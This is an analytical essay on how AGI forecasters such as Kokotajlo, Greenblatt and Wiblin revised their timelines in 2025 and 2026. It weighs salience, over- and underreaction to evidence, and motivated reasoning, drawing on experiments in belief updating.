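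By then, according to a reader's comment on the update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was less than two and a half years away, so his expected wait was about the same as in January 2025, after doubling and then halving. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview from the same summer, he gives the end of 2028 as his median for another milestone, full AI R&D automation. The project moved its forecasts earlier again in November 2026, when METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing.

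Kokotajlo's forecast moved by more years in 2025 than in April 2026, but that doesn't mean he is more responsive to bad news. In a reply to a reader about its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project explained that computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly in the more distant future. A setback that pushes progress into those slower years therefore delays AGI by more time than an equal gain would save.

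### Greenblatt's forecast in log-odds

Ryan Greenblatt's revisions are easier to measure because he gave three probabilities with the same deadline and nearly the same milestone. At the start of 2025, he put the chance of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 at about 25%. In August, writing for Redwood Research, he lowered it to about 15%. The following spring, he raised it to "a bit below 30%".

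The last figure needs a correction because Greenblatt's 30% is his probability for parity in AI R&D, as he explains in a footnote to that post for Redwood Research. Parity is the point at which a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. Full automation is harder because firing all those people would have to slow the work by only about 5%, and he gave it a probability of perhaps 26%. The table converts each figure to log-odds, the scale on which the same evidence moves every forecaster by the same amount.

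| Forecast | Probability by the end of 2028 | Odds | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 0.33 | −1.10 | |
| August 2025 | 15% | 0.18 | −1.73 | −0.64 |
| Spring 2026, as announced (taken as 29%) | a bit below 30% | 0.41 | −0.90 | +0.84 |
| Spring 2026, same milestone as before | about 26% | 0.35 | −1.05 | +0.69 |

By the headline figure, Greenblatt seems to have responded about a third more strongly to good news than to bad. With the corrected figure, the two revisions are almost the same size. The remaining difference is too small to mean anything, since an August probability of 16% instead of 15% would have made the fall 0.56 and the rise 0.61. He also says his forecasts are unstable, and that they moved somewhat later in the week before he published the spring post just because he thought about the question more.

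Even without news, his probability should fall as less time remains. If full automation was equally likely to arrive at any moment, his 25% would have fallen to about 21.6% by August 2025, when about 3.4 of the original four years remained. Elapsed time could therefore explain about 3.4 of the ten points he took off. His 15% would likewise have fallen to about 12.5% by spring 2026, but he raised it to 26%. With those corrections, bad news moved him by about 0.45 in log-odds and good news by about 0.9, twice as much.

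That is the largest asymmetry that can reasonably be inferred from the numbers, and the true one is probably much smaller. Full automation was very unlikely to arrive during 2025 or early 2026, because it depended on several earlier steps that nobody had yet achieved. The corrections are therefore upper limits, and the uncorrected changes of −0.64 and +0.69 are closer to what he should have attributed to news.

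In August he lowered his 2033 forecast from 50% to 45%, a change of only 0.20 in log-odds. Elapsed time could account for nearly three of those five percentage points. His disappointment in 2025 mostly concerned the chance of very early automation and barely affected his view of the following decade.

### Was the evidence equally strong?

Greenblatt set out his reasoning both times, so it is possible to compare how strong the evidence was in each case.

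In August 2025 he worked through what would have to happen before the deadline. He expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that pace, AI would take about four years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which was already beyond the end of 2028. He put the chance of reaching that level by the start of 2028 at about 25%. He expected AI to need roughly another two years after that to do all of the engineering in AI research, and perhaps three to 18 months more to do the research as well. The deadline could be met only if the trend became much faster or there was a major breakthrough, and neither had happened in 2025.

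By spring 2026 several models in succession had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. He said one or two strong releases wouldn't have changed his mind much, since some are bound to be better than others. He also tested the models on two software projects he thought would take a person between three and 30 years. The models completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. Tasks like these are easy for an AI to check, so it can write tests, find its own mistakes and keep trying. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long.

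That is an error of a factor of five. His forecast for GPT-5 the year before was much closer. In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* (2025), posted shortly before the release, he predicted a time horizon of 2.75 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, about a sixth less. He revised his views about as much after a mild disappointment as after a big positive surprise, so relative to the size of his errors, he seems *more* responsive to bad news.

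However, the errors aren't equally informative about the end of 2028. GPT-5 was the last of several results that counted against a scenario in which companies would quickly get large gains from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Much of his 25% had depended on something like that. The surprise in 2026 was larger, but it concerned a type of task that makes up a small part of AI research. Most of the research involves expensive experiments or requires good judgement about what to try, and he thought AI's judgement was poor and improving slowly. He also saw models make foolish mistakes when he used them to automate research. Given this, his two revisions look roughly proportionate to the evidence.

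This is less clear for his median date. A reader of the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues noticed that Greenblatt's median for full automation was now early 2031, about two years earlier than at the start of 2025. The reader calculated that the latest trend in time horizons would bring month-long tasks only about six months closer than Greenblatt had expected in August. Greenblatt replied that he now also expected faster progress, more help from AI in speeding up research and an earlier start to the period when each doubling takes less time than the last. After rechecking his numbers he moved his median slightly later, but most of the gap remained. So he had returned to about his original probability for 2028 but raised his probabilities for the years just after it.

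In the spring post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt explains why good and bad results needn't shift a median by equal amounts in opposite directions. Several uncertain factors could each delay AGI by a long time, and those possible delays make his median later. If one factor turns out exactly as he expected, he can rule out its worst delays, so his median moves earlier. He had expected doublings to become faster at some point. Seeing this happen when he expected would have shortened his timeline, and it happened slightly sooner.

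### Was he slower to accept the disappointment?

In a July 2025 post, Greenblatt wondered whether he had "insufficiently updated" on the year's results and was still relying on "cached beliefs", conclusions he had reached earlier and not reconsidered. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, released in February and May, had both fallen somewhat short of what the fast scenario implied. He had become less convinced of that scenario but hadn't worked out what this meant for his AGI forecast.

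He dealt with the problem by planning to reconsider two to six weeks after GPT-5's release, when people would know more about what it could do. He also said in advance that a time horizon of more than six hours would mean progress was fast and would probably continue. A result below the roughly three hours predicted by the recent trend would be strong evidence against the fast scenario. GPT-5 came in below trend, and he cut his forecast within the month. Few forecasters have come as close to a full test of responsiveness, though he hadn't specified how much he would change his forecast.

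He revised his forecast about six months after the first disappointing release. His revision in the other direction took less than three months, from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 to February 2026, when he did most of his updating. He responded faster to the good news, but the strong models also arrived closer together, and in both cases he waited for about three releases before making a large change.

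Peter Wildeford had made almost the same prediction about GPT-5 as Greenblatt. He expected a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% chance that it would be between 1.4 and 4.4 hours. The result fell short of his estimate by slightly more than it fell short of Greenblatt's, but he kept his median AGI date at 2033. He considered the release neither a disappointment nor a reason for excitement.

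The two men disagreed less than their forecasts suggest. Wildeford also thought GPT-5 was strong evidence against extremely rapid progress from reinforcement learning. Ruling out the fastest scenarios greatly reduces the probability of automation by 2028 but has little effect on a median eight years away. If Wildeford had published a probability for 2028, he might have lowered it as Greenblatt did. One of his readers argued that even the median should have moved later, because a result on trend makes a forecaster more certain, and when the range of possible dates has a long tail on the late side, greater certainty brings the median closer to the mean, which is later.

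### FutureSearch's comparison of 15 forecasts

Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland are only three forecasters, and they talk to one another, so others might have behaved differently. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (April 2026), by FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting and research tools, compared a wider group. It included forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts with some measure of uncertainty. Their definitions of what they were forecasting also had to be close to FutureSearch's, which is AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

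Fifteen entries qualified. Thirteen are individuals, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the researcher Yoshua Bengio. The other two are Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. The pattern has three parts:

- From about 2023 to early 2025, most moved earlier. Tamay Besiroglu was an exception.
- During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Wildeford and Metaculus moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier.
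- From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved earlier.

Some of these entries can be compared with more detailed records. Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's forecasts fit the pattern. Lifland's fits less neatly, since he shortened his timeline by a year in April 2025 before he lengthened it by four. Metaculus users also shortened theirs in January and February 2025, before their long move toward later dates. Wildeford's post on GPT-5 shows that its release didn't cause whatever change he made in 2025. Todd's move fits his later conclusion that most people had underestimated AI, but the chart shows only the direction of his move, so he may have been responding to the models of 2025 or to something else.

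FutureSearch rounded the time at which each forecast was made to one of four dates: about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. It counted some revisions from January 2026 as late 2025. Kokotajlo moved slightly later between November 2025 and January 2026, and under this rule a move like his counts toward the year when forecasts moved later, not as an exception in the following months, when they all moved earlier. The turn was probably less abrupt than it looks in the chart. FutureSearch also admits that its definition of AGI is a bit of a stretch for some of the forecasters, so a few of the revisions could partly reflect a change in the milestone being forecast.

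The unanimity is less impressive because the forecasters did not work independently. Thomas Larsen belongs to the AI Futures Project along with Kokotajlo and Lifland. Lifland attributes part of his January 2024 change of view to Cotra's. Jurkovic developed the argument that moved Kokotajlo in February 2025, and in August 2025 Greenblatt persuaded Kokotajlo to push his forecast later. A year after that, Kokotajlo was still partly deferring to Greenblatt and Lifland on how quickly coding uplift was doubling. At least six of the thirteen individuals are therefore linked by people changing one another's minds. All thirteen also saw the same few models.

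FutureSearch's selection favours people who revise their forecasts publicly. It leaves out anyone who published a date in 2023 and never mentioned it again, even if they privately changed their mind. It also leaves out anyone who gives only vague predictions, which FutureSearch says is true of most famous people in AI. Its claim about early 2026 covers only people who changed their forecasts, so people who looked at the same models and saw no reason to change theirs are not counted as evidence against it.

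At least six of the entries in this sample moved their forecasts later in 2025, which refutes the claim that AGI forecasters never do so. The sample can't show whether they moved far enough, because Greenblatt is the only one of these forecasters who has published enough of his expectations to test that in both directions. FutureSearch's author ended the comparison by admitting that he felt he already knew which way his forecast would move next.

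## Are breakthroughs easier to notice than disappointments?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland sometimes named the AI models that had changed their minds when they moved their AGI dates earlier, but never when they moved them later. One possible reason is salience, or how readily something catches attention. A breakthrough usually arrives as a product that people can try, while a disappointment is often the absence of an expected advance. This probably delays some revisions to later dates. But a launch that goes badly also catches attention, so salience is more likely to make forecasts swing too far in both directions than to keep them permanently too early.

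### The salience argument

Suppose a forecaster expects that by the end of the year an AI agent will be able to do a small company's bookkeeping without help. If a company releases such an agent in March, she will hear about it that day. She can try it, her colleagues will talk about it, and she will probably reconsider her AGI forecast within the week. If nobody releases one, the evidence against her forecast builds up a little each month, but no event prompts her to look at it. Even in December, she will notice the missing agent only if she remembers what she expected.

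So far, this shows only that she will accept bad news late. If she reconsiders her forecast in January in light of the whole year, the delay does no lasting harm. Her date will stay too early only if she never accounts for the months she missed. That could happen if she next thinks about AGI when another strong model comes out, and compares it with the previous model instead of with what she had expected by then.

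### Surprise at what one had predicted

A new model can change a forecaster's mind even if she predicted it. One philosopher who studies the dangers of AI had expected language models to improve quickly and had no theory of why they would stop. He was still partly surprised when he used the models of early 2023, because he hadn't believed his own view at a gut level. That April, researchers published a simulation, similar to *The Sims*, in which 25 AI characters organised a Valentine's Day party. It made him feel more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation himself, although a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming and he had agreed.

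He considered this a mistake, because he could have drawn the same conclusion in advance. An expected result justifies only a small revision. If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and is 90% sure that a strong model will come out this year, its arrival should raise her estimate to no more than about 33%. If she raises it to 45%, either the model was better than she expected or her intuition had lagged behind her explicit view.

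This is one person's account of how worried he was about AI, not of when he expected AGI. He also noticed the opposite effect. An AI that wins a mathematics olympiad sounds astonishing in advance, but by the time one does, readers' own lives are much the same and it seems ordinary. A forecast that jumps after a launch might therefore slip back as the novelty wears off, even without bad news.

### Disappointments that people noticed

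Salience does not always favour good news. The launch of GPT-5 was a disappointment tied to a specific event, and Wiblin describes it as exactly on trend but "a massive flop" in the public imagination. Attention to the launch made an ordinary result look like a failure, when the release of one of the best models yet could have made people more optimistic.

Disappointments that build up slowly, without a launch, can also change a forecaster's mind. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful in producing his show. He asked them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays, and rated them five out of ten. They could improve as he corrected them within a session, but they forgot his preferences by the next one. He said this had lengthened his timeline. He gave even odds that AI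 would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, but he didn't give his earlier date, so the size of the revision is unknown.

Patel noticed the problem because he kept running into it, but people can also make a weakness easy to notice by setting up a test. The only evidence from 2026 that moved Wiblin towards later AGI was that AI was still bad at messy, real-world work. His most vivid example was a café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had put an AI system in charge. The system hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

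The eggs are memorable but hard to interpret. Wiblin points out that most new cafés run by humans fail too, and that AI systems have improved at this kind of work. He doesn't know of any test that shows whether they are improving faster at it than at coding, or more slowly. A memorable failure can therefore lead a forecaster to update too much, just as a memorable success can.

### The reversals of late 2025

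According to Wiblin, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and that somebody had handed around a "powerful alien tool".

Wiblin presents this as a complete reversal, but the December remarks he quotes are about programming and give no timeline. They show that Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents, but not that he had changed his forecast. Someone could be astonished by a coding agent and still think agents are ten years away from doing most office jobs.

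Wiblin had a similar experience. He set out to explain why people's timelines were getting longer, but the mood reversed as he was finishing his research. He called the resulting episode possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". His own forecast changed much less than the mood did. In January 2026, he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it would start to become plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July, he would have been shocked to see it in 2026 and thought it plausible in 2028.

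He gave five reasons for moving his forecast earlier, and not all of them were easy to notice. The arrival of useful agents was hard to miss. But he also cited Redwood Research's finding that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of a human's for the same task, even as the tasks got longer. He had previously thought that AI was on its way to costing more than people, so this corrected a mistake in his own argument. In May 2026 an OpenAI model famously disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but this didn't change his forecast because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics.

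Wiblin's explanation for the sudden success of agents may also explain why opinion swung so sharply. He thinks models improved steadily until they made few enough mistakes at each step to finish a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish 13% of such tasks, and one that does so 99.5% of the time will finish 61%. People who try the first agent will probably give up on it but may start using the second every day. People who judge progress by whether a tool is useful to them will therefore underestimate steady improvement for a while and then feel that everything has changed at once.

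A striking result can also turn out to mean less than it first seemed. When Anthropic released its Mythos model, a graph of the company's capability index showed about six months of progress in three. Wiblin found it the most shocking graph in the release notes, because AGI would arrive twice as fast if that pace continued. But over the next two months, progress returned to roughly its old rate. He concluded that training a much larger model had probably produced a one-time jump, though he cautioned that two data points weren't enough to be sure. He still saw the jump as a reason to expect AGI sooner, but no longer as a sign that progress had permanently sped up.

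### Experiments with strong and weak evidence

Experiments suggest that whether people update too much or too little depends heavily on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. The participants then estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits so that the card ranged from nearly worthless to very strong evidence. Almost everyone updated in the right direction, but they treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were and gave the strongest too little weight.

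The results roughly fit a simple formula, in which strength is the change in log-odds that the evidence justifies:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

People react correctly to evidence with a strength of about 0.59, such as a card that indicates the right deck 64% of the time. They overreact to weaker evidence and underreact to stronger evidence.

The researchers found the same pattern outside the card game. They asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of a game as it went on, and the fans reacted too much to baskets in the first quarter and too little to baskets in the last. In betting on about 260,000 sporting events, and in the prices of options on American shares, the implied probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. AGI is probably years away, so most news about it is weak evidence, and forecasters who behave like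 these markets would overreact to both breakthroughs and disappointments.

The formula can also be used to compare a dramatic launch with a year of modest results. Suppose the launch justifies raising a forecaster's log-odds of AGI by 2030 by 1.2, and each month of the disappointing year justifies lowering them by 0.1, so the whole year is as informative as the launch. If she starts at 30%, she should move to 59% after the launch or 11% after the year. If she reacts like the card players, she will instead move to 54% or 6%. In log-odds, she would respond nearly twice as strongly to the slow disappointment as to the breakthrough, which is the opposite of what the salience argument predicts.

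However, this assumes that she notices the bad news every month. Augenblick and colleagues warn that people may ignore very weak news, and cite a 2014 study by Stefano Giglio and Kelly Shue, which found that financial markets underreact to the passage of time. If the forecaster overlooks six of the twelve months, she will respond slightly less to the year's bad news than to the launch. So in this example, salience would tilt her towards early dates only if she missed at least half of the bad months.

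A famous launch may also be weak evidence about AGI. If so, people are likely to overreact to it when they agree on what it means. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to update too little when they can't tell whether a result is good or bad news. GPT-5 could have led forecasters to overreact or underreact, depending on whether they followed the public reaction or the conflicting measurements.

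Other research links overreaction to distant forecasts and complicated subjects. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) summarises studies in which economic forecasters mostly overreacted, especially over long horizons, but underreacted more over short horizons and when changes tended to persist. AI forecasts look similar. Superforecasters revised too little when predicting benchmark scores a year or two ahead, while Metaculus users moved their AGI dates by decades. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes a model in which people pay attention to whatever is salient and then process it imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction in complex environments, which would include AGI forecasting.

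How much forecasters update may also depend on how a question is worded. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that the same people underreacted to evidence when judging the state that produced it, but overreacted when predicting future outcomes. After a strong release, a forecaster might therefore revise too little if asked whether current methods can lead to AGI, and too much if asked what AI will achieve next year. An AGI date depends on both judgements, so this finding doesn't show whether forecasters would revise it too little or too much.

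### Small, frequent revisions

Forecasters who revise often and in small steps tend to be more accurate. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who answered 481 questions about world events between 2011 and 2015. They divided the forecasters by how often they revised and by how much. The groups had these average Brier scores, where lower is better:

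| | Frequent revisions | Infrequent revisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Small revisions** | 0.292 | 0.394 |
| **Large revisions** | 0.374 | 0.432 |

People wouldn't necessarily become more accurate by making smaller revisions. The forecasters who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller revisions, the final forecasts got worse by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the final forecasts by only 0.3%, which suggests that forecasters revised slightly too little on average. But their forecasts were too volatile on a test based on Augenblick and Rabin's measure of movement. Both can be true if people go back and forth but their final forecasts still don't move far enough from their first ones.

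A good forecaster who makes frequent, small revisions would notice early signs of a breakthrough and need to change her forecast only a little after the launch. During a disappointing year, she would lower her probability by a point or two many times. A forecaster who seldom looks at her forecast would leave it unchanged for months, then make a large revision when something reminded her. Frequent revision was the best predictor of how accurate people were by the end of a question, which supports reviewing AGI forecasts on a schedule, as the AI Futures Project does, instead of waiting for a launch.

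The comparison has limits, because half of the tournament's questions lasted less than three months and most of the news arrived gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, where researchers publish a few very informative results. Major AI releases are somewhat like drug trial results, so a large revision after one isn't necessarily a sign of poor forecasting.

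### A lasting tilt or swings?

Noticing breakthroughs more easily would keep forecasters' AGI dates too early only if they kept overlooking disappointments, and in 2025 they didn't. Reasoning models' failure to generalise wasn't tied to a launch date, but Metaculus users and several well-known forecasters still moved their AGI dates later. Greenblatt took longer to act on disappointing releases than on the strong ones that followed. Such delays make a forecast too early only temporarily, and the correction may come all at once when an event such as GPT-5's launch prompts people to reconsider.

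Swings in both directions fit the longer history better. Metaculus users moved one AGI forecast much earlier after GPT-3, then most of the way back without any obvious bad news. Wiblin says that since 2021 the mood about AI has jumped up and down "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". A forecaster swayed by those moods would probably predict too early a date just after a celebrated launch and too late a date just after a notorious flop. The clearest exception is a forecaster who reconsiders only when an impressive model comes out. They could stay too optimistic for years, because a quiet year would never prompt a revision.

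## Does motivated reasoning favour earlier or later dates?

Motivated reasoning could push AGI dates earlier or later, depending on what the forecaster wants to be true. It means giving more weight to evidence for a conclusion one would like to reach, so forecasters who do it would revise their beliefs more after welcome news than after equally informative unwelcome news. Someone who dreads AGI, for example, will welcome a weak model release and so would update more on it than on an equally informative breakthrough. Psychologists and economists disagree about how common the bias is, and most AGI forecasters have motives for favouring both earlier and later dates.

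### Experiments on welcome news

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people to estimate their own chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw how often the event happens to people like them, and in a second session they estimated again. If the average risk of cancer was 30%, the news was welcome to a participant who had put her own risk at 40% and unwelcome to one who had said 10%. The average slope relating the size of the revision to the size of the error was 0.72 after welcome news and 0.33 after unwelcome news, and all 19 participants showed a difference in that direction. Participants remembered both kinds of figures equally well, so forgetting the unwelcome ones doesn't explain the difference.

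Economists have run similar experiments with messages of known reliability, which lets them calculate how much people should change their estimates. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, gave 656 students an IQ test and asked each for the probability that they had scored in the top half. Each student received four messages, one at a time, about which half they were in. Each message had a 75% chance of being right, so it should have tripled the student's odds or cut them to a third. A student who started at 50% should have moved to 75% or 25% after the first message.

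On average, students revised their estimates only 35% as far as they should have, and those who received positive feedback moved 15% further than those who received negative feedback. Students who got two positive and two negative messages had no net reason to change their estimates, but they became more confident. When students instead estimated the performance of a "robot", their revisions were much closer to the correct ones, which suggests that the wish to think well of themselves caused much of the bias. Students who did well on the test were just as biased as those who did badly. The published version of *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022) reports the same overall pattern.

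Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied people's beliefs about their own intelligence and beauty. After welcome feedback, participants revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After unwelcome feedback, their revisions were erratic and depended little on the strength of the evidence, and they became reluctant to learn more. In a control task on a neutral subject, the direction of the news made no difference.

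A 15% difference in weight adds up over time. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, then sees ten encouraging results and ten discouraging ones, each of which should move her log-odds by 0.3. She should end at 30%, where she started. If she gives the encouraging results 15% more weight, she will end at 40%, and if she gives the extra weight to the discouraging ones instead, she will end at 21%.

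### The dispute over the evidence

Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that people with no wish to be optimistic could produce the results of the misfortunes experiment. It measures a participant's error by comparing her estimate of her own risk with the average. But she may have good reasons to think she differs from the average, and she should keep those reasons when she learns what the average is. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, set out the formula that critics use for the correct revision:

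new odds = odds of the true average × (odds of her own risk ÷ odds of the average she had assumed)

Suppose the true average risk of a lung disease is 30%. A smoker assumed the average was 40% and put her own risk at 50%. A non-smoker assumed it was 20% and put hers at 10%. Both were wrong about the average by 10 points, and both gave a personal risk 20 points away from the true average. By the formula, the smoker should lower her estimate of her own risk by 11 points, to 39%, but the non-smoker should raise hers by only 6, to 16%. The experiment would count their errors as equal, so they would appear to favour welcome news even though both updated perfectly.

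Pleasant events can test this. If people merely lower their estimates more readily than they raise them, they should look pessimistic about winning a prize or getting a promotion. Shah and colleagues found that pattern, but Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, found optimism for both kinds of event and blamed the critics' methods. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* found neither pattern for pleasant events. Its healthy participants revised their estimates by 7.8 points after both welcome and unwelcome news. For misfortunes, they revised by 12.5 points after welcome news and 8 after unwelcome news, but the difference between the two kinds of event could have been due to chance.

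If wishes cause biased updating, people should show no bias about neutral events. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports three preregistered experiments, with 300 people in total, that found apparently biased updating about such events. The results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways the researchers couldn't explain. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2023 that Burton's team had changed the task in ways that create false positives, and that three of the four methods of analysis showed no bias in the team's data. In Garrett and Sharot's new experiment, 100 people estimated the chances of events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and showed no bias. But that experiment wasn't preregistered, and Sharot had co-written the original study, so the dispute still needs an independent replication.

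The experiments with messages of known reliability avoid this problem, but their results also conflict. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, tested 326 people on four events: two rolls of virtual dice, a question about historical temperatures and their own performance on a quiz. He randomly gave some of them an $80 stake in the outcome. Participants gave more weight to negative messages than to positive ones, whether or not the event involved their pride or money. A run of negative messages strengthened the tendency. The dice rolls showed a similar asymmetry to the quiz, although they didn't involve pride. If he had only compared participants' own quiz performance with somebody else's, he might have concluded that pride was distorting their judgement.

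After several strong AI releases in a row, an AGI forecaster might give the next one too much weight because it fits the pattern, whatever she hopes will happen. An observer who knew that she owned shares in an AI company could easily mistake this for wishful thinking.

### What each group wants to believe

The direction in which motivated reasoning pushes an AGI date depends on what the forecaster wants. People can favour a belief because they would like it to be true or because holding it benefits them, and these motives often conflict. For someone who fears that AGI will be catastrophic, a late date is a relief. But if that person also runs a research group that depends on donors' sense of urgency, an early date helps pay salaries. The table gives opposite predictions for each of three groups, and each prediction follows from a plausible motive.

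| Group | Motive | Results given too much weight | Bias in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Their shares and the importance of their work | Breakthroughs | Earlier |
| Company staff | Hope that there is time to make AI safe | Disappointments | Later |
| Safety researchers | Fear of AGI | Disappointments | Later |
| Safety researchers | Funding, standing and a sense of purpose | Breakthroughs | Earlier |
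| Sceptics | A reputation for seeing through hype, or a job that AI threatens | Disappointments | Later |
| Sceptics | Hope for the cures or wealth that AGI might bring | Breakthroughs | Earlier |

People usually assume that company staff and safety researchers lean towards early dates and sceptics towards late ones. Motivated reasoning produces this pattern only if money matters most to company staff, and standing matters more to safety researchers than their fear of the technology. Both conditions may hold, but they are assumptions about people's psychology that don't follow from the theory.

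The experiments give little support to money as a motive, though it is the one people mention most often. Coutts found no effect from an $80 stake, and Barron's *Belief updating* (2021), which tested purely financial stakes, found no tendency to favour good news. Shares in an AI company can be worth far more than $80, so these results don't rule out bias among investors and staff, but the case against them rests more on suspicion than on evidence. A chief executive who names an early date while raising money may also be exaggerating deliberately, in which case his private forecast could be sound.

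Fear could bias forecasts in either direction, because it should make people want AGI to come late but may also make AGI seem likelier. In two of the five studies in Harris, de Molière and colleagues' *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), participants overestimated the chances of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones. A safety researcher might therefore lean towards early dates because the prospect is so bad, even with nothing to gain from predicting them.

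Pride is the motive with the best experimental support. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that prior beliefs could explain asymmetric updating about risks to the population, but not about risks to oneself. The arrival of AGI is an event in the world, so this evidence suggests that people should be fairly even-handed about it. But news about AGI also reflects on a forecaster's own skill. A breakthrough suggests that she is perceptive if she has said AGI is near, and a disappointment does the same if she has spent years calling it hype. Pride would then favour whichever date she has already defended, whether early or late.

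How far away the predicted date is may also matter. The dissertation *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* describes a 2022 experiment in which people updated optimistically about their own rank when they didn't expect to learn it soon, but evenly when they were about to find out. A forecaster who predicts AGI in 2028 will soon learn whether she was right, but one who predicts 2060 may not find out during her career. If the finding carries over, motives should distort late forecasts more than early ones, and AGI dates more than predictions of next year's benchmark scores.

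### Who becomes a forecaster

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI and to publish forecasts, so published forecasts would lean early even if nobody reasoned badly. Suppose 1,000 people study the question without bias, and 250 expect AGI in each decade from the 2030s to the 2060s. Of those who expect it in the 2030s, 40% take up the subject professionally and publish a forecast. For the later decades, the shares are 10%, 4% and 2%. Of the 140 published forecasts, 100 (71%) are for the 2030s, although only a quarter of the original group expected AGI that early.

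Lifland used to discount the views of people who worked on AI to correct for this. In the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, he recalls treating them as "biased toward / selected for short timelines". Bias and selection both justify some discount on the dates these people give. Bias is also a reason to distrust how they respond to new results, but if the field merely attracts people who already expected AGI soon, their revisions may be as even-handed as anyone's.

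A discount for selection can also be too large. Some people join the field because they studied the evidence and found it persuasive, so ignoring their views means ignoring what they learned. By April 2025, Lifland's own median had moved to 2031, much closer to the views he had discounted. That suggests he discounted them too heavily, though AGI hasn't arrived, so this can't yet be confirmed. He attributes part of the move to spending time around people with shorter timelines, so selection may have affected him as well.

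Selection can also hide revisions towards later dates. After a long disappointment, some people may decide that AGI is decades away and turn to other work without publishing a new date, so the average published date would hardly change. Surveying the same people over time avoids this problem only if the surveys still include those who have left the field.

### Looking for motives in the record

The strongest argument that motives matter is that AGI forecasting leaves so much room for them. The evidence is ambiguous, a forecaster can choose whether to rely on time horizons, revenue or her own experience of using AI, and she may not learn for years whether she was right. Many forecasters have also staked their careers or reputations on a view, and the IQ experiment suggests that intelligence doesn't protect people from motivated reasoning. About 10% of the students in that experiment were willing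 to pay to avoid learning how they had done. A forecaster can avoid unwelcome news for free by not looking at the measurements that would test her view.

Direct comparisons of forecasters by motive are scarce. The AI Digest survey comes closest, because its respondents were unusually worried about AI. According to Epoch AI, three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If they had wanted their fears confirmed, they should have overestimated how dangerous AI would become in 2025. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models in three areas. OpenAI raised all three ratings, to which the median respondent had given a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

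So these worried forecasters do not seem to have exaggerated the danger, at least over one year. They did expect more public concern about technology than there was, perhaps because they hoped others would come to share their worries. But three ratings are very few, and some respondents gave low forecasts because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to report dangerous abilities. The survey also didn't compare respondents by employer, and it measured their forecasts only once, so it doesn't show how they revised them.

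Motives alone also cannot easily explain the revisions of 2025. In FutureSearch's comparison, Amodei, who runs an AI company, moved in the same direction that year as Kokotajlo and Lifland, who fear what AI companies are building. If wishes had determined the direction, people with opposing interests should have moved in opposite directions. Motives may still have affected how far each of them moved, but the records are too imprecise to show it. A 15% bias like the students' would be too small to detect even in Greenblatt's record, which is easier to measure than most.

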